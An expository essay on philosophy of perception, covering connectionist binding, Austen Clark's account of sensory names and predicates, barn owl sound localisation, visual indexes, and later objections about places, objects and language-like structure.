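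His clearest example comes from Kurt Gödel's method of turning logical formulas into numbers. Suppose that "not" has the number 3 and "P" the number 5. "Not P" then has the number

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The number 1944 is 2³ × 3⁵, so anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times it divides by 2 and by 3, but neither digit appears in "1944". Jordan Pollack had already trained a network that packed a sequence of items into a single activation pattern and unpacked them in the right order. Van Gelder wrote that "representations of structure need not be structured representations," and he saw nothing in Pollack's patterns that could count as one of the items.

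Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such parts can't explain anything. When a machine prints "P & Q", the tape contains a "P" that can affect what the machine does next. In a tensor product, they argued, the parts are not tokened, meaning that no actual instance of them is present, so they can't cause anything. The activity of the whole grid causes whatever happens next, and "green" would be only our description of what someone could extract from it.

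They are right that the grid does the causing. But a process can depend on how the grid was put together without extracting anything from it. Suppose we replace each row (x, y) of the grid with overlapping places by (0.6x + 0.8y, 0.8x − 0.6y). The top row becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the bottom row becomes (1, 0), which is the grid for "green here, red there". This operation swaps the contents of the two places, whatever colours they hold, and never produces a separate vector for red or green. It therefore meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that mental processes be sensitive to structure.

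Fodor and McLaughlin also raised an objection that is harder to answer. Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but they wanted to know why minds have to be, and nothing forces a network to multiply fillers by roles. The same objection can be made against symbols, since a programmer could write rules that accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that a classical theory would "have to go out of its way" to allow this. They were right, but the same is true of a network that multiplies any filler by any role.

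The other half of the dilemma is that a network with structured patterns merely implements a symbol system. Whether that is true depends on how accurately the network implements one. With an exact key, the grid behaves like a set of labelled boxes, and a description in terms of symbols captures everything that affects its answers. If the network uses the place vectors themselves as keys, it mixes up colours in ways that depend on the angles between those vectors, which a description in terms of symbols would not predict.

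### How much of an alphabet is needed

With the tensor product, a system can attribute two features to one subject without using separate symbols, like the letters of an alphabet, or placing the parts next to one another. The roles can also come from a continuum. Smolensky gives the example of a moment in time represented by a peak of activity across a row of units, where the peak for time 4.2 is slightly to the right of the peak for time 4. A touch at 21.4 cm along the arm could be a role in the same way.

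Distinct symbols become more useful when the result of one step is the input to the next. Suppose a network reads both places with the overlapping vectors, gets red and green strengths of (1, 0.6) for here and (0.6, 1) for there, and binds those answers to the same places again. The next reading of "here" is (1.36, 1.2), so green is now 88 per cent as strong as red, and after another round it is 97 per cent as strong. The network could prevent this by using exact keys or by replacing each answer with the nearest colour on a fixed list, which restores part of an alphabet. A single step, such as aiming a hand at an itch, doesn't need such a list, but a long chain of reasoning probably needs some protection of this kind.

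Smolensky also chose the multiplication himself, which leaves open whether a network would learn to combine patterns systematically. In *Connectionism and Systematicity*, Phillips (1994) argued that the usual networks of the time, as researchers used them, could not demonstrate strong systematicity, roughly the ability to handle familiar words in positions where they never occurred during training. He also thought van Gelder's distinction was not the critical issue.

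*Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) reports a later, more encouraging result. A network received descriptions of scenes with two to four blocks, pyramids or cylinders of various colours and sizes. Each object had an arbitrary label, such as L2, and its properties arrived one at a time in random order, so only the label connected "large L2" with "red L2". The network then received a sentence such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block", sound by sound, and had to identify the labelled objects it described. It succeeded with sentences and scenes that were not in its training. The paper concludes, partly from a simplified version of the network, that it had learned to store combinations by multiplying and adding activation patterns, although it was built without units reserved for whole combinations.

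## Austen Clark's proposal of 2000: sensory names and sensory predicates

Smolensky's multiplication can attach a colour to a place, but it doesn't explain why the pattern for the place counts as referring to it. In a 2000 book, Austen Clark tried to explain this for the senses. His main example is an itch on the foot. He starts with how the itch feels and moves in steps to what the neurons might be doing.

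### From an itch to a pair of patterns

Clark starts with how an itch feels, setting aside its location. An itch resembles a pain in some ways and a tickle in others, and a tingle can turn gradually into either a tickle or an itch. With enough judgements of similarity, psychologists can arrange sensations in a space where similar ones lie close together. Nobody knew how many dimensions this space has for bodily sensations, so Clark assumed three. A typical itch then has the coordinates (i, j, k), and people are less likely to call a sensation an itch the further it lies from that point.

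These coordinates only summarise similarities. Clark next supposes that neuroscientists discover how the nervous system registers each dimension. The itchy quality then corresponds to an activation pattern, (αi, αj, αk), probably somewhere in the touch cortex, and this pattern is the sensory predicate. It would distinguish an itch from a tickle anywhere on the body, but the same pattern would occur whether the foot or the elbow itched.

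To account for the location, Clark imagines that the skin has 100,000 distinct receptive fields, and calls all the neurons that share one field a pool. Pool 101 has its field on the foot, and any pool can set off the itch pattern. If pool 101 does so, the person feels the itch on the foot. The description has now gone through three stages:

an itch on the foot

quality (i, j, k) at region R

activation pattern (αi, αj, αk) tied to place code [p1 … pm]

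The place code is the sensory name. The number 101 alone cannot give the location, because receptive fields overlap. The location depends on the distribution of activity over many pools, as with the touch at 21.4 cm along the arm, so a list pairing each pool with one patch of skin is not enough. Two numbers fix a point on the skin's surface, but a stabbing pain also has depth, a shooting pain moves, and every sensation happens at some time. Clark's "regions" are therefore regions of space at a time. He writes the place code as a vector of m numbers because it must vary in as many ways as the locations that people can tell apart.

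Clark's account of touch doesn't include a mechanism for tying a quality pattern to a place code. A single itch involves only one of each, so they can hardly be mismatched. But if the foot itches while the elbow tickles, two of each are active, and something has to represent which quality goes with which place. Multiplying each quality pattern by its place code would work, and so would a map of the body with a separate copy of the quality pattern at each location.

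### Why the code is about the foot

Nothing in pool 101 indicates where its receptive field is. Clark imagines someone trapped in the touch cortex with an unlabeled meter on every neuron. This person could see that pool 101 was active but could never deduce that the trouble was on the foot.

Clark answers that the systems downstream, which he calls consumers of the code, only have to respond differently to pool 101 than to pool 102. No part of the brain has to deduce the location. For example, an infant with an itch squirms and flails, mostly to no effect, until a hand lands on the foot and scratches, and the itch stops. The infant's brain can then associate that pattern of activity with that movement, and a later itch nearby will tend to produce a similar movement. Without such consumers, an observer could still infer the location from the pool, but the animal could not use it.

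This also helps to explain why the code refers to the foot and not to something nearer. Correlation can't fix reference, because an itch would then be about the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Activity in the touch cortex correlates better with activity there than with events in the skin. Reference doesn't require a nerve fibre at the place either, since people hear distant sirens. Clark therefore requires that the quality appear to be at the place and that, when all goes well, its cause be there too. Information must also keep flowing from the place to the sensation, and the code must help the animal act on the place. The thalamus doesn't meet these conditions, because people don't feel the itch there and the code doesn't help them act on it.

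Without the qualification "when all goes well," Clark's account would not allow a sensation to refer to the wrong place. Clark says that all goes well when sensory mechanisms work as they should, and he leaves it to psychologists and neuroscientists to describe these cases. This assumes we already have some idea of what the mechanisms are for.

### What Clark concedes and what he still claims

Clark lists the differences between these patterns and words. Activation patterns merge into one another by degrees, without the boundaries that separate words. They aren't built from a finite alphabet of distinct, recognisable symbols, and they have no word order to vary. Clark concludes that the place code is not literally a name and that the itch pattern is not literally a predicate. He thought "sensory identifier" might be a better term, but kept "sensory name" because it was provocative. In a footnote,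 he calls discrete symbols a critical invention that separates language from sensation.

Clark still claims that the two patterns have semantic roles with the same structure as those of names and predicates. The place code picks out what the sensation is about, and the quality pattern describes it. Places and qualities also differ as Strawson's subjects and predicates do, since only qualities exclude one another. Sellars's vocabulary of sense contained only predicates, and Clark supplies the missing names. Levine, in *Thoughts on sensory representation*, a commentary on the book, calls these names "proto-singular terms", which is probably a safer label. Cohen (2004), in *Objects, Places, and Perception*, writes out Clark's argument in logical notation but adds that neither he nor Clark thinks perception has anything like that format.

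Sensory names are also much more limited than ordinary ones, because a sensation can only be about places that are affecting the senses. Someone in Connecticut can talk about Oklahoma but can't hear anything there without a telephone. In Clark's example, the visual state of a bird flying over Niagara Falls may briefly refer to the same place as the words "Niagara Falls", but the bird has no name it could use for the falls from elsewhere. Of the singular terms philosophers usually discuss, place codes are therefore closer to "there" than to "Kyoto" or "Feynman".

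### Errors as a test

We can easily describe almost any device in semantic terms, for example by saying that a thermostat refers to the living room and describes it as cold. Clark thought such vocabulary is worth using only if it serves a purpose, and that in ordinary language one of its purposes is to diagnose mistakes, such as when a waiter asks for the right bill at the wrong table. If place codes are names, some illusions should involve the right place and the wrong quality, and others the reverse.

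Clark's example of sensing the right place with the wrong quality is neon colour spreading. A pattern of black lines on white paper includes some pink segments, and the white paper between those segments also looks pink. In the version Clark discusses, people seem to see a solid pink ring. They can point to where the ring appears, but most of the paper there is white. They can be wrong about the colour of that part of the page only if their visual system has picked it out.

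Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, looked for the spreading colour in brain scans. They trained a decoder on people's brain responses to natural images, then used it to reconstruct images from the brain activity of seven people looking at illusions. For one version of neon spreading, in which coloured line segments seem to fill a disc, the reconstructions contained a broad red area. When a small gap in the lines weakened or abolished the illusion, most of the red disappeared from the reconstructions, although the picture contained the same red segments. The difference was statistically reliable in all seven people when the decoder used the whole visual cortex, but in only three of six for another version of the illusion. Reconstructions made from the pictures instead of brain activity showed no spreading, so the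 reconstruction method alone did not produce it.

The brain activity therefore represented red roughly where people see it, although none was there. But it isn't obvious that this is an error about quality, because the lines really are pink, and the visual system may have the right colour but put it in the wrong place. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* describes the colour as escaping the boundaries of a real figure and filling the area around it, which sounds more like misplacement. In Clark's favour, the lines keep their colour and position, so nothing has moved, and the extra pink belongs to an area that the observer can pick out correctly. How an illusion looks may not settle which kind of error it is, because that depends on what the mechanisms for place and quality are doing. Researchers know much more about these mechanisms in the barn owl's hearing.

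### A sound from the wrong side

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by the sound of its footsteps. When the owl hears something, it quickly turns its head towards the source, even if the sound ends before the turn begins. Experimenters can therefore measure where the owl located a sound, and can use earphones to control what reaches each ear. The difference in arrival time between the ears predicts how far left or right the owl turns, and the difference in loudness predicts how far up or down. Loudness indicates height because the higher ear points downwards and the lower ear points upwards.

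The owl's ears are at most 6 cm apart, so a sound takes no more than about 180 microseconds to get from one to the other, whereas even the fastest neurons can fire only once every 1,000 microseconds. The owl's brain measures these small time differences in roughly the way Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948. Fibres from the two ears enter the same group of neurons from opposite sides, and a signal takes a few microseconds to travel from one branch of a fibre to the next. Each neuron responds most when signals from both ears reach it together. If a sound reaches the right ear 50 microseconds early, the signals meet at neurons that the right ear's signal takes 50 microseconds longer to reach. The location of the most active neurons therefore indicates the time difference, which makes this a place code.

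The incoming signals follow the crests of the sound wave, and the crests are so alike that it is hard to tell which ones to match. A 5 kHz tone has a crest every 200 microseconds. Suppose each crest reaches the right ear 50 microseconds before the left. The next crest then reaches the right ear 150 microseconds after the first one reached the left. Matching those two crests would suggest that the sound came from the left and reached that ear 150 microseconds early. If a lead at the right ear counts as positive, the true peak of activity is at 50 microseconds and a false one is at −150. The next possible delay, 250 microseconds, is longer than the owl's head allows.

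Moving a sound 20 degrees from straight ahead changes the delay by about 42 microseconds. At that rate, the true peak corresponds to a source 24 degrees to the right, and the rival peak to a source 71 degrees to the left. Suppose both groups of neurons fire 100 spikes on average. On one occasion, random variation might give 96 at the true peak and 103 at the rival. If later stages follow the larger peak, the owl turns left, even though it may have registered the tone's pitch and loudness correctly.

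Clark describes a case like this as misreference. The neurons are working normally, since they always vary somewhat, and later stages interpret the code in the usual way. A peak at −150 normally comes from a sound on the left, and in this case it still refers to the left. Clark compares this to a speaker who says "Bob" instead of "Rob". "Bob" still refers to Bob, but the speaker produced the wrong name.

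Footsteps contain many frequencies, and that removes most of the ambiguity. With a true delay of 50 microseconds, three tones would produce peaks at these delays:

5 kHz (a crest every 200 microseconds): −150 and 50

6.25 kHz (every 160 microseconds): −110 and 50

8 kHz (every 125 microseconds): −75, 50 and 175

Only 50 appears in all three rows. Suppose that each neuron's response varies smoothly between 100 spikes when the crests match and none when they are half a cycle apart. The responses at 50 then add up to 300 spikes over the three tones. At −150 the total is about 160 (100 + 50 + 10). The next-highest total is only about 210, near −100, so a random difference of seven spikes can no longer change the result.

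The owl's brain adds up responses across frequencies at a later stage, which fits the owl's behaviour. Takahashi reported in 1989 that owls precisely locate sounds with many frequencies, but respond to a short, high-pitched tone as though it had more than one source. This is good evidence that the code can be ambiguous. Clark also supposes, without presenting it as a recorded case, that noise sometimes makes the owl choose the wrong location. This is plausible, and the circuit makes clear how the error would arise. People make similar mistakes, especially between front and back. Clark imagines an office worker who hears a telephone ringing down the hall, rushes towards it, and realises at the next ring that it is in the other direction.

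### Names that are partly right

The owl uses one mechanism for left and right and another for up and down, so it could get the height of a sound right and the side wrong. People can make the same kind of error with depth. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe once opened her eyes and saw the black striking surface of an upright matchbox a few inches away. She got its direction right but took it for something like a thick post, three or four feet off.

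Clark says that such errors have no counterpart in language. That is true of proper names like "Bob" and "Kyoto", which can't be partly correct. But map references are also singular terms, and they can have the right latitude and the wrong longitude. Place codes seem to resemble map references more than proper names. Like map references, they have parts that can be wrong separately, and a small change usually makes them refer to a nearby place.

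Sensory names may also never be empty in the way that "Santa Claus" is. If someone hallucinates hoofbeats behind them, there is no horse, but the sensation might still refer to the place behind them and describe it wrongly. Clark thought that an empty sensory name would have to be a properly formed pattern to which the usual rules for matching patterns with places didn't apply, and he wasn't sure that even hallucinations would qualify. He considered phantom limbs a more definite case of misreference, because the person feels something where there is no longer any limb. Ronald Melzack reported in 1992 that scratching the place where a phantom limb seems to be can sometimes relieve an itch in it.

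### A tap on the wrong hand

Experimenters have measured something close to misreference in touch. In *External location of touch is constructed post-hoc based on limb choice* (Maij, Seegelke and colleagues, 2020), people drew both hands about 30 cm towards their bodies, sometimes crossing or uncrossing their arms. Around the time of the movement, they felt a tap on each hand, 110 milliseconds apart. They then pointed to where the first tap had happened, using the hand they thought had been tapped first. They chose the wrong hand on more than 15 per cent of trials even with their arms uncrossed. When there was only one tap, they chose the correct hand 99.5 per cent of the time.

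On the trials with the wrong hand, people pointed to where that hand had been at the time of the first tap, rather than to where either tap had occurred. They had combined the right time with the wrong hand, so this error too was partly right.

Maij and colleagues concluded that people first decide which hand was touched and then reconstruct where that hand was, rather than automatically locating the touch in the surrounding space. This creates a problem for Clark, who held that explaining where a sensation appears to be, how the system tells places apart, and what the sensation refers to is a single task. If people work out the place in the room only when they need it, the original sensation may refer to a place on the skin but not yet to one in the room. Clark could accept this, since he thinks the brain uses several coordinate systems and translates between them, but then the touch would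 have no single sensory name.

The experiment doesn't provide the contrast that Clark's test requires, because the two taps were alike and people had no chance to get the quality wrong. The error may also begin as a mistake about which tap came first. Which hand people assign a touch to also seems to depend partly on experience. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* cites findings that people blind from birth don't assign touches to the wrong hand when their hands are crossed.

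### Two names for one place

Two names can refer to one thing without their users knowing it. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but somebody had to discover that, so "the Morning Star is the Evening Star" is informative in a way that "the Morning Star is the Morning Star" is not. Clark argues that if sensations refer, there should be discoveries of this kind in sensation too.

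One of Clark's examples is a mechanic bolting together a large piece of sheet metal with many holes. The mechanic holds the bolt on one side of the sheet and the nut on the other, and can't see either hand. The mechanic feels hole after hole with both index fingers until the fingertips meet, and so discovers that this hole, felt with the left hand, is that hole, felt with the right. Anyone can confirm that this isn't trivial by starting with both arms behind the head and trying to bring their index fingertips together without looking.

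Double vision is another example. If you hold up a finger and look past it at something distant, you see two blurry fingers. If you point at one with your other hand, you point at both. A child who notices this has learned that two apparent places are one. Identities can also hold between places perceived through different senses, as when the mechanic finally gets the bolt into a visible hole that the hand kept missing.

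These examples help to distinguish a sensory name from the place it names, since two patterns name the same place. They also explain an apparent exception to the rule that one place can't have two colours. Clark suggests looking at a red book cover with both eyes, one of them through a rolled-up sheet of paper. The same spot looks more strongly red through the tube than to the other eye. If each eye supplies its own name for the spot, each name still has only one colour attached, and the conflict arises only when someone recognises that both names refer to the same spot.

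It's fair to object that the mechanic and the child are thinking, not just sensing. Clark compares sensation to feature-placing languages, which cannot state that two things are identical. Bats are a better example for his purpose. A bat's brain has separate maps for features such as a target's distance and speed. To catch a moth, the bat has to treat a location in one map as belonging to the same target as a location in another, and its dives show that it does. It can do this without any concept of identity or of a lasting object, because it has a way of coordinating the maps, which is also what joining features requires.

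### How much the argument proves

The two kinds of error are not enough to make one pattern a name and the other a predicate. Suppose a camera measures the hue and brightness of a light with separate circuits. It can get either one right and the other wrong, but nobody would say that the hue names something and the brightness describes it. Any two measurements that can fail separately would pass the same test. Places are different because they collect qualities, one from each family, and because animals act on them. Clark argues for both points, but his arguments don't come from the errors.

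The owl's neural activity peaked at −150 when the delay was 50. We can say that much without semantic terms, but to call it a mistake we seem to need some notion of representation, because a peak at −150 is normal in itself and is wrong only because it is supposed to indicate where the sound is. Calling part of the representation a "name" adds that this part determines which place the rest is about. Clark was content with this modest claim. He thought that once we know what a sensory system can and can't do, whether to call it real reference or only an imitation is a question about words.

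The evidence is stronger for the owl than for the itch. Neuroscientists have traced the owl's circuit from its ears to a map of directions. Clark called his account of the itch speculative, and he assumed most of its details, including the three dimensions and the 100,000 receptive fields, to show how an explanation could go.

Cohen accepted Clark's argument that perception attributes features to individuals, but noted that Clark moves very quickly from there to the claim that these individuals are places. Places could serve as the individuals, and they would also explain why we see colours at particular locations, but something else that has a location might do both as well.

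## Objections and replies since 2001: places, objects and language-like structure

Ordinary objects are the obvious alternative to places. If asked what is red in the room, most people would mention the raspberry on the table, not the region of space it fills. In 2004 Cohen proposed that vision, too, usually attributes features to objects rather than places, and Mohan Matthen, another philosopher of perception, defended a similar view that year. An object can be the common subject of a colour and a shape just as well as a place can, and it has its colour wherever it is.

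This objection concerns only the name role, since Cohen accepted the rest of Clark's account of how vision attributes qualities.

### Two things in one place

If places are the subjects, as Clark holds, one place can supply only one subject. Cohen imagined a fine red mist drifting into the same region as a granular green mist. If people could still tell this mixture from one of granular red mist and fine green mist, their visual systems would need two subjects for that one place.

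Erik Blaser, Zenon Pylyshyn and Alex Holcombe had already tried something similar in 2000, and Cohen used their experiment as evidence. They superimposed two small striped discs on a screen. Neither disc moved, but each kept changing its tilt, the width of its stripes and its colour, which ranged from grey to red. Observers had to follow the disc that started with a clockwise tilt and identify it ten seconds later. Four people were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The discs often passed each other in tilt, colour or stripe width, so observers could not reliably identify the right one by looking for, say, the redder disc.

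In a second experiment, each feature of each disc made a small, sudden jump, and people judged the direction of two jumps at once. They were right 80 per cent of the time when both jumps belonged to the same disc, almost as often as when they judged only one jump (83 per cent). When the jumps belonged to different discs, they were right 69 per cent of the time. Someone who could attend to only one disc, and guessed about the other, would average about (83 + 50) ÷ 2 = 66.5 per cent. People therefore seem to have had access to all the features of one disc at a time, as one would expect if the disc was the features' common subject.

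A defender of places could say that the visual system divides the shared region into tiny patches, each belonging to one disc. Cohen replied that a small enough patch has no stripe width to register. The defender could also say that people saw the discs at different depths. Observers in a similar study described the display as flat, and a much larger difference in depth didn't improve their performance, but Cohen (2024), in *On locational sensory individuals and spacetime*, grants that ruling out this explanation will take more work. Clark's regions are regions of space at a time, and the discs were never in the same place at exactly the same time, because they appeared in alternate frames at 117 frames per second. That probably doesn't help Clark, because people saw both discs as present throughout.

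### Following what moves

In a 2002 review of Clark's book, Susanna Siegel asked how someone who could only assign features to places would see that a basketball on its way to the basket was one ball. The ball keeps its colour and shape but moves through a series of places.

People can follow several things in this way at once. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical white crosses. One to five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and pressed a key if a small square flashed over a target. They missed 9.3 per cent of these flashes overall, and 14.4 per cent when there were five targets. They wrongly pressed the key for a flash over a non-target on only 4.9 per cent of trials.

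A target differed from the other crosses only in its history. A student might have kept track of the targets by moving attention from one to the next, storing each location, and later returning to whichever cross was nearest to it. But if each move takes 30 milliseconds and storing each location takes 50, a round of five targets takes 400 milliseconds, during which the fastest crosses travel almost 4 degrees of visual angle. Other crosses could come within 0.75 degrees of a target, so attention would often return to the wrong one. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment in which, on cautious assumptions, this strategy would succeed at most about 40 per cent of the time, but people succeeded 87 per cent of the time.

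Pylyshyn's explanation, in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (2001), is that the visual system has four or five internal pointers, which he calls visual indexes. On his account, something in the scene attracts an index, for example by appearing suddenly, and the index then sticks to it as it moves. The visual system doesn't have to record the thing's colour, shape or location. People can track objects that pass behind a barrier, even an invisible one, as long as the objects disappear gradually along its edge. People do much worse if the objects vanish all at once and reappear at the right time and place.

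An index plays the role of a name in an unusually pure form because it can pick something out without describing it, as "Feynman" does on Kripke's account. Pylyshyn preferred to compare it to the word "that", because an index stops referring when its object goes out of view. Indexes are few and separate, unlike place codes, which shade into one another.

Pylyshyn's indexes fit less well with Clark's test, which requires that names can go wrong. Pylyshyn held that a purely causal connection leaves no room for misperception. If an index slips from a target to a passing cross, it then refers to the cross, and the only mistake is that the person still treats it as marking the target. An index can misrefer only if something else in the system, such as a memory of the task, depends on the index having stayed on the same object.

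Another objection is that the visual system probably uses features when it follows objects. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) describe the standard theory, in which a position marker attaches to an object's location and then moves with the object. Their experiments on objects that briefly passed out of sight suggested that the visual system also uses surface features, such as colour, to determine whether the object that reappears is the same one. It might use different features in different circumstances. In that case, an index would still be a name, but it would depend partly on descriptions to stay attached to its object.

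### Clark's reply in terms of proto-objects

Clark responded in 2004 by adding visual indexes to his account, which now had three ways of referring. Feature-placing picks out places, indexes pick out a handful of "proto-objects", and language picks out individuals that speakers can count and recognise again. Pylyshyn uses "proto-object" for something more than a local feature but less than a recognised physical object. On Clark's view, early vision names places and a slightly later stage names proto-objects.

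Clark argued that the later stage depends on the earlier one. Before an index can attach to a cross, the visual system must separate the cross from its background by registering that one place is brighter than the next. Indexes can't mark all these places, because ten crosses have far more stretches of edge than anyone has indexes. Cohen conceded that regions of space probably are the subjects at the earlier stage, but maintained that objects become the subjects for colours and shapes. This concession is larger than he made it sound, because Clark's proposal was mainly about the early stages of sensing.

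Matthen made the more radical objection that before vision picks out objects, it represents only the spatial layout of the retina. As Levine explains, Clark had distinguished the redness of a ball from the property of a sensation that makes it a sensation of red. Clark meant his names to refer to places outside the body or on its surface. If Matthen is right, the earliest visual place codes don't refer to such places.

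In *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, the philosopher Quilty-Dunn cites evidence against this. People can estimate the average size of many circles at a glance, even when there are too many to attend to individually. Hee Yeon Im and Sang Chul Chong surrounded circles with larger ones, which make the inner circles look smaller, or with smaller ones, which make them look larger. People's estimates of the average followed the apparent sizes, not the sizes of the images on the retina. Later experiments with distance cues gave similar results. The visual system therefore seems to represent more than the retinal image even without attention to each circle.

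Clark also objected that what indexes pick out aren't really objects. The eye can follow an ocean wave, for example, even though waves merge and split and their parts are always changing. If the same arrangement of water appears later, whether it is the same wave may be only a question of words. Cohen replied that visual objects only have to be things that vision can track and attach features to, even if they don't satisfy a metaphysician's definition. This seems right, but it makes the object view less intuitive than the raspberry example made it seem, since an index can name anything the eye can follow. Skrzypulec (2015), in *Two Types of Visual Objects*, adds that psychologists have incompatible notions of a visual object. They describe an object as a combination of features, much like Russell's tomato, when they explain how vision organises a scene, but they use a different notion when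 they explain how an object persists.

Another dispute was about attention to empty space. If an arrow points to one side of a screen, people identify a target there faster, even though nothing is there until the target appears. Clark took this to mean that attention can be directed at a place. Cohen suggested that people attend to the edge of the monitor instead. He also pointed out that attending to a place isn't the same as attributing a quality to it. This second reply is better because it works even if the place is empty.

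In 2024 Cohen raised the problem of movement again. If vision represents its subjects as moving, and those subjects are places, then vision represents a place as changing its place. That makes no sense, and we would need a second set of spatial dimensions just to say where the place was. Cohen says this is also a problem for mixed views if they include places that vision represents as moving. But Clark's two stages seem to avoid it, because a place can have movement as a feature without itself moving. A sign that warns of a strong current attributes movement to a stretch of river, and "rightward motion here" could work in the same way. The indexes would then represent that a single ball moved along the whole path.

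Another critic questioned whether the vocabulary of a feature-placing language can show that sensation has no objects. If sensation can do everything Clark thinks it can, it may need a larger vocabulary than he allows. Even if the vocabulary is as small as he says, sensation might still separate one object from another. Clark's example of the bat supports this objection, since the bat coordinates its maps in a way that a feature-placing language can't express.

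Strawson's work suggests the opposite worry, that places depend on objects. Places are all much alike, so we may be able to tell them apart only by their relations to things. Campbell argues in *Objects and Objectivity* that we can nevertheless identify places without identifying objects. Touch seems to be an example, since someone can locate an itch on the foot without perceiving any object that itches.

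Cohen limited his argument to vision, so it hardly affects Clark's account of the itch. Clark doubted that every sense has names. He asked whether anyone can distinguish a smell that is both acrid and musty from an acrid smell and a separate musty one. If not, human smell may have only predicates, as Sellars's vocabulary did.

### Describing without predicating

Other philosophers have questioned whether perception has predicates. In the phrase "that round thing", the word "round" helps to pick something out, while in the sentence "that thing is round", the speaker uses it to say something about a thing already picked out. It can also appear in "if that thing is round, it will roll", where the speaker isn't claiming that anything is round. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that perception has only the equivalent of the phrase. He calls the part corresponding to "round" a perceptual attributive,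 and reserves "predicate" for something that can also be used as "round" is in the two sentences. Aquinas's followers had drawn much the same line between sensing and judging.

Burge accepts that perception describes things and can describe them wrongly. Someone who sees an oval plate as round, for example, misattributes roundness to it. His objection therefore leaves intact the predicate role that Clark needs. It does count against calling the result a language, since attributives can't appear under "if" or "not". It also makes misattribution harder to separate from misreference, because a wrong attributive might cause both if it helps determine which thing the perception is about.

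Michael Rescorla made an objection in 2009 that bears directly on predication. He was writing about maps, which resemble place codes because both put markers at locations. If a map marks some areas as forest, a blank area means there is no forest there. But the sentence "There is forest at A" doesn't imply anything about other places. Rescorla concluded that putting a marker on a map differs from attaching a predicate to a name.

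The difference is real, but it may come from a convention about completeness and not from how the marker combines with the location. A railway timetable consists of words and numbers, yet if it lists no train at 9.40, passengers conclude that there isn't one. When the neurons for red at a given place are quiet, later stages might respond as though nothing red is there, or as though nothing is known about that place. The grid of colours and places from Smolensky's scheme could be used either way. If later stages treat silence as meaning that nothing red is there, a sensory map would have a limited form of "not", which Strawson's feature-placing language lacks.

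Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that a creature could think with maps, because maps have parts that recombine according to rules. Anyone who can draw the well north of the tree can also draw the tree north of the well, so maps have the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded of thought. In 2018 she argued that maps still lack the structure of sentences, whose parts have unequal roles and can be nested inside one another without limit. A map arranges its parts in a single layout, with no such hierarchy. For Clark, this is mostly an objection to the word "language", since a system of maps could pick out places and attribute features to them without anything like grammar.

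### Pictures without separate names

Quilty-Dunn argues that a system can bind features without a separate part for the subject. A colour photograph of a marble cylinder and a wooden cube differs from one of a wooden cylinder and a marble cube, so photographs solve the binding problem. The sentence "That is a green marble cylinder" uses different words for the colour, the texture and the shape, but in the photograph the same patch carries all three, and no part of the patch only names or only describes.

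On this account, each small part of the picture is a point in a space whose dimensions include position as well as color. A red pixel in column 3 and row 7 might be (red, 3, 7), with further numbers for brightness and saturation.

Quilty-Dunn's evidence that vision uses such pictures includes a 2008 experiment by Toby Mordkoff and Rachel Halterman. People pressed a left or right key depending on a coloured shape in the middle of the screen, and ignored coloured shapes on either side. The side shapes were combinations of colour and shape that never appeared in the middle, so no key was assigned to them. But some combinations, such as a yellow diamond, tended to appear when the left key was correct. These combinations helped people respond to the middle shape when the key they usually appeared with was correct, and hindered them when it wasn't. This happened even when only the combination,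 and neither the colour nor the shape by itself, predicted the key. People had apparently joined colour and shape without attending to them, contrary to the usual version of Treisman's theory.

Recordings from the brain also count against the idea that early vision processes colour and shape separately. In 2019 Anupam Garg and colleagues found that most colour-selective cells in the primary visual cortex were also selective for the orientation of edges. But such cells can't explain binding on their own, because people can also bind new combinations of features and see two nearly identical objects as separate (Yu and Lau 2023).

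This is an objection to the name role, at least if a name has to be a separate part of the pattern. But positions and colours in the picture still differ in the way Strawson's subjects and predicates do. The picture also avoids the trouble with "hither" and "thither", because qualities that go together are values of the same pixel, which gives them a common subject without adding a name for it. Quilty-Dunn leaves open whether the pixel's content is best understood as attributing qualities to something.

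### The revived language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue in *The best game in town* (2022) that some mental representations are much more like sentences than Clark supposed. They revive Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought, which they define by six properties. Its representations have separate parts, which keep their identity when they change roles. The representations combine predicates with arguments, as "is red" combines with "that". They also include logical operators such as "not" and "or", support many kinds of inference, and can have abstract content. A system could have some of these properties without the others, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the properties tend to occur together. They accept that the mind also uses pictures and associations.

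Much of their case about vision concerns object files, the temporary records that the visual system keeps of individual objects. In 2011, Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez asked people to remember the colour and tilt of several objects. People who had completely forgotten one feature of an object could often still report the other. If memory held a picture, losing the patch for that object should usually have destroyed both features. The result suggests that an object file stores the two features separately, as two predicates attached to one subject.

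Object files also seem to contain more than appearances. If a letter briefly appears inside a box and the box then moves, people recognise the same letter faster when it reappears in that box than in another. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found a similar benefit between words and pictures. Seeing the word "fish" in a box, for example, can help people recognise a picture of a fish in the same box. The word and the picture look nothing alike, so the file must record what they have in common.

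Quilty-Dunn and colleagues draw their evidence for logical operators from studies of infants and animals. In a monkey experiment published in 2021, researchers hid food in one container of each of two pairs. When the monkeys learned that one container was empty, they tended to choose its partner, which was certain to have food, over the containers in the other pair, which had even odds. This fits the inference "A or B; not A; therefore B". But a monkey could also make this choice by raising its estimate for the partner from 50 to 100 per cent, which requires some representation of how the containers are related but perhaps no symbol for "or".

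The memory experiment is better evidence for separate parts than for discrete symbols. In Smolensky's scheme, one group of units could hold the product of red and an object's index, and another group the product of tilted and the same index. Damage to one group would leave the other intact, although both hold continuous patterns. Fougnie and Alvarez also found that errors were less independent for pairs of features that the brain encodes jointly. Overlapping populations of neurons would explain these degrees of independence better than symbols would, because symbols are either separate or not.

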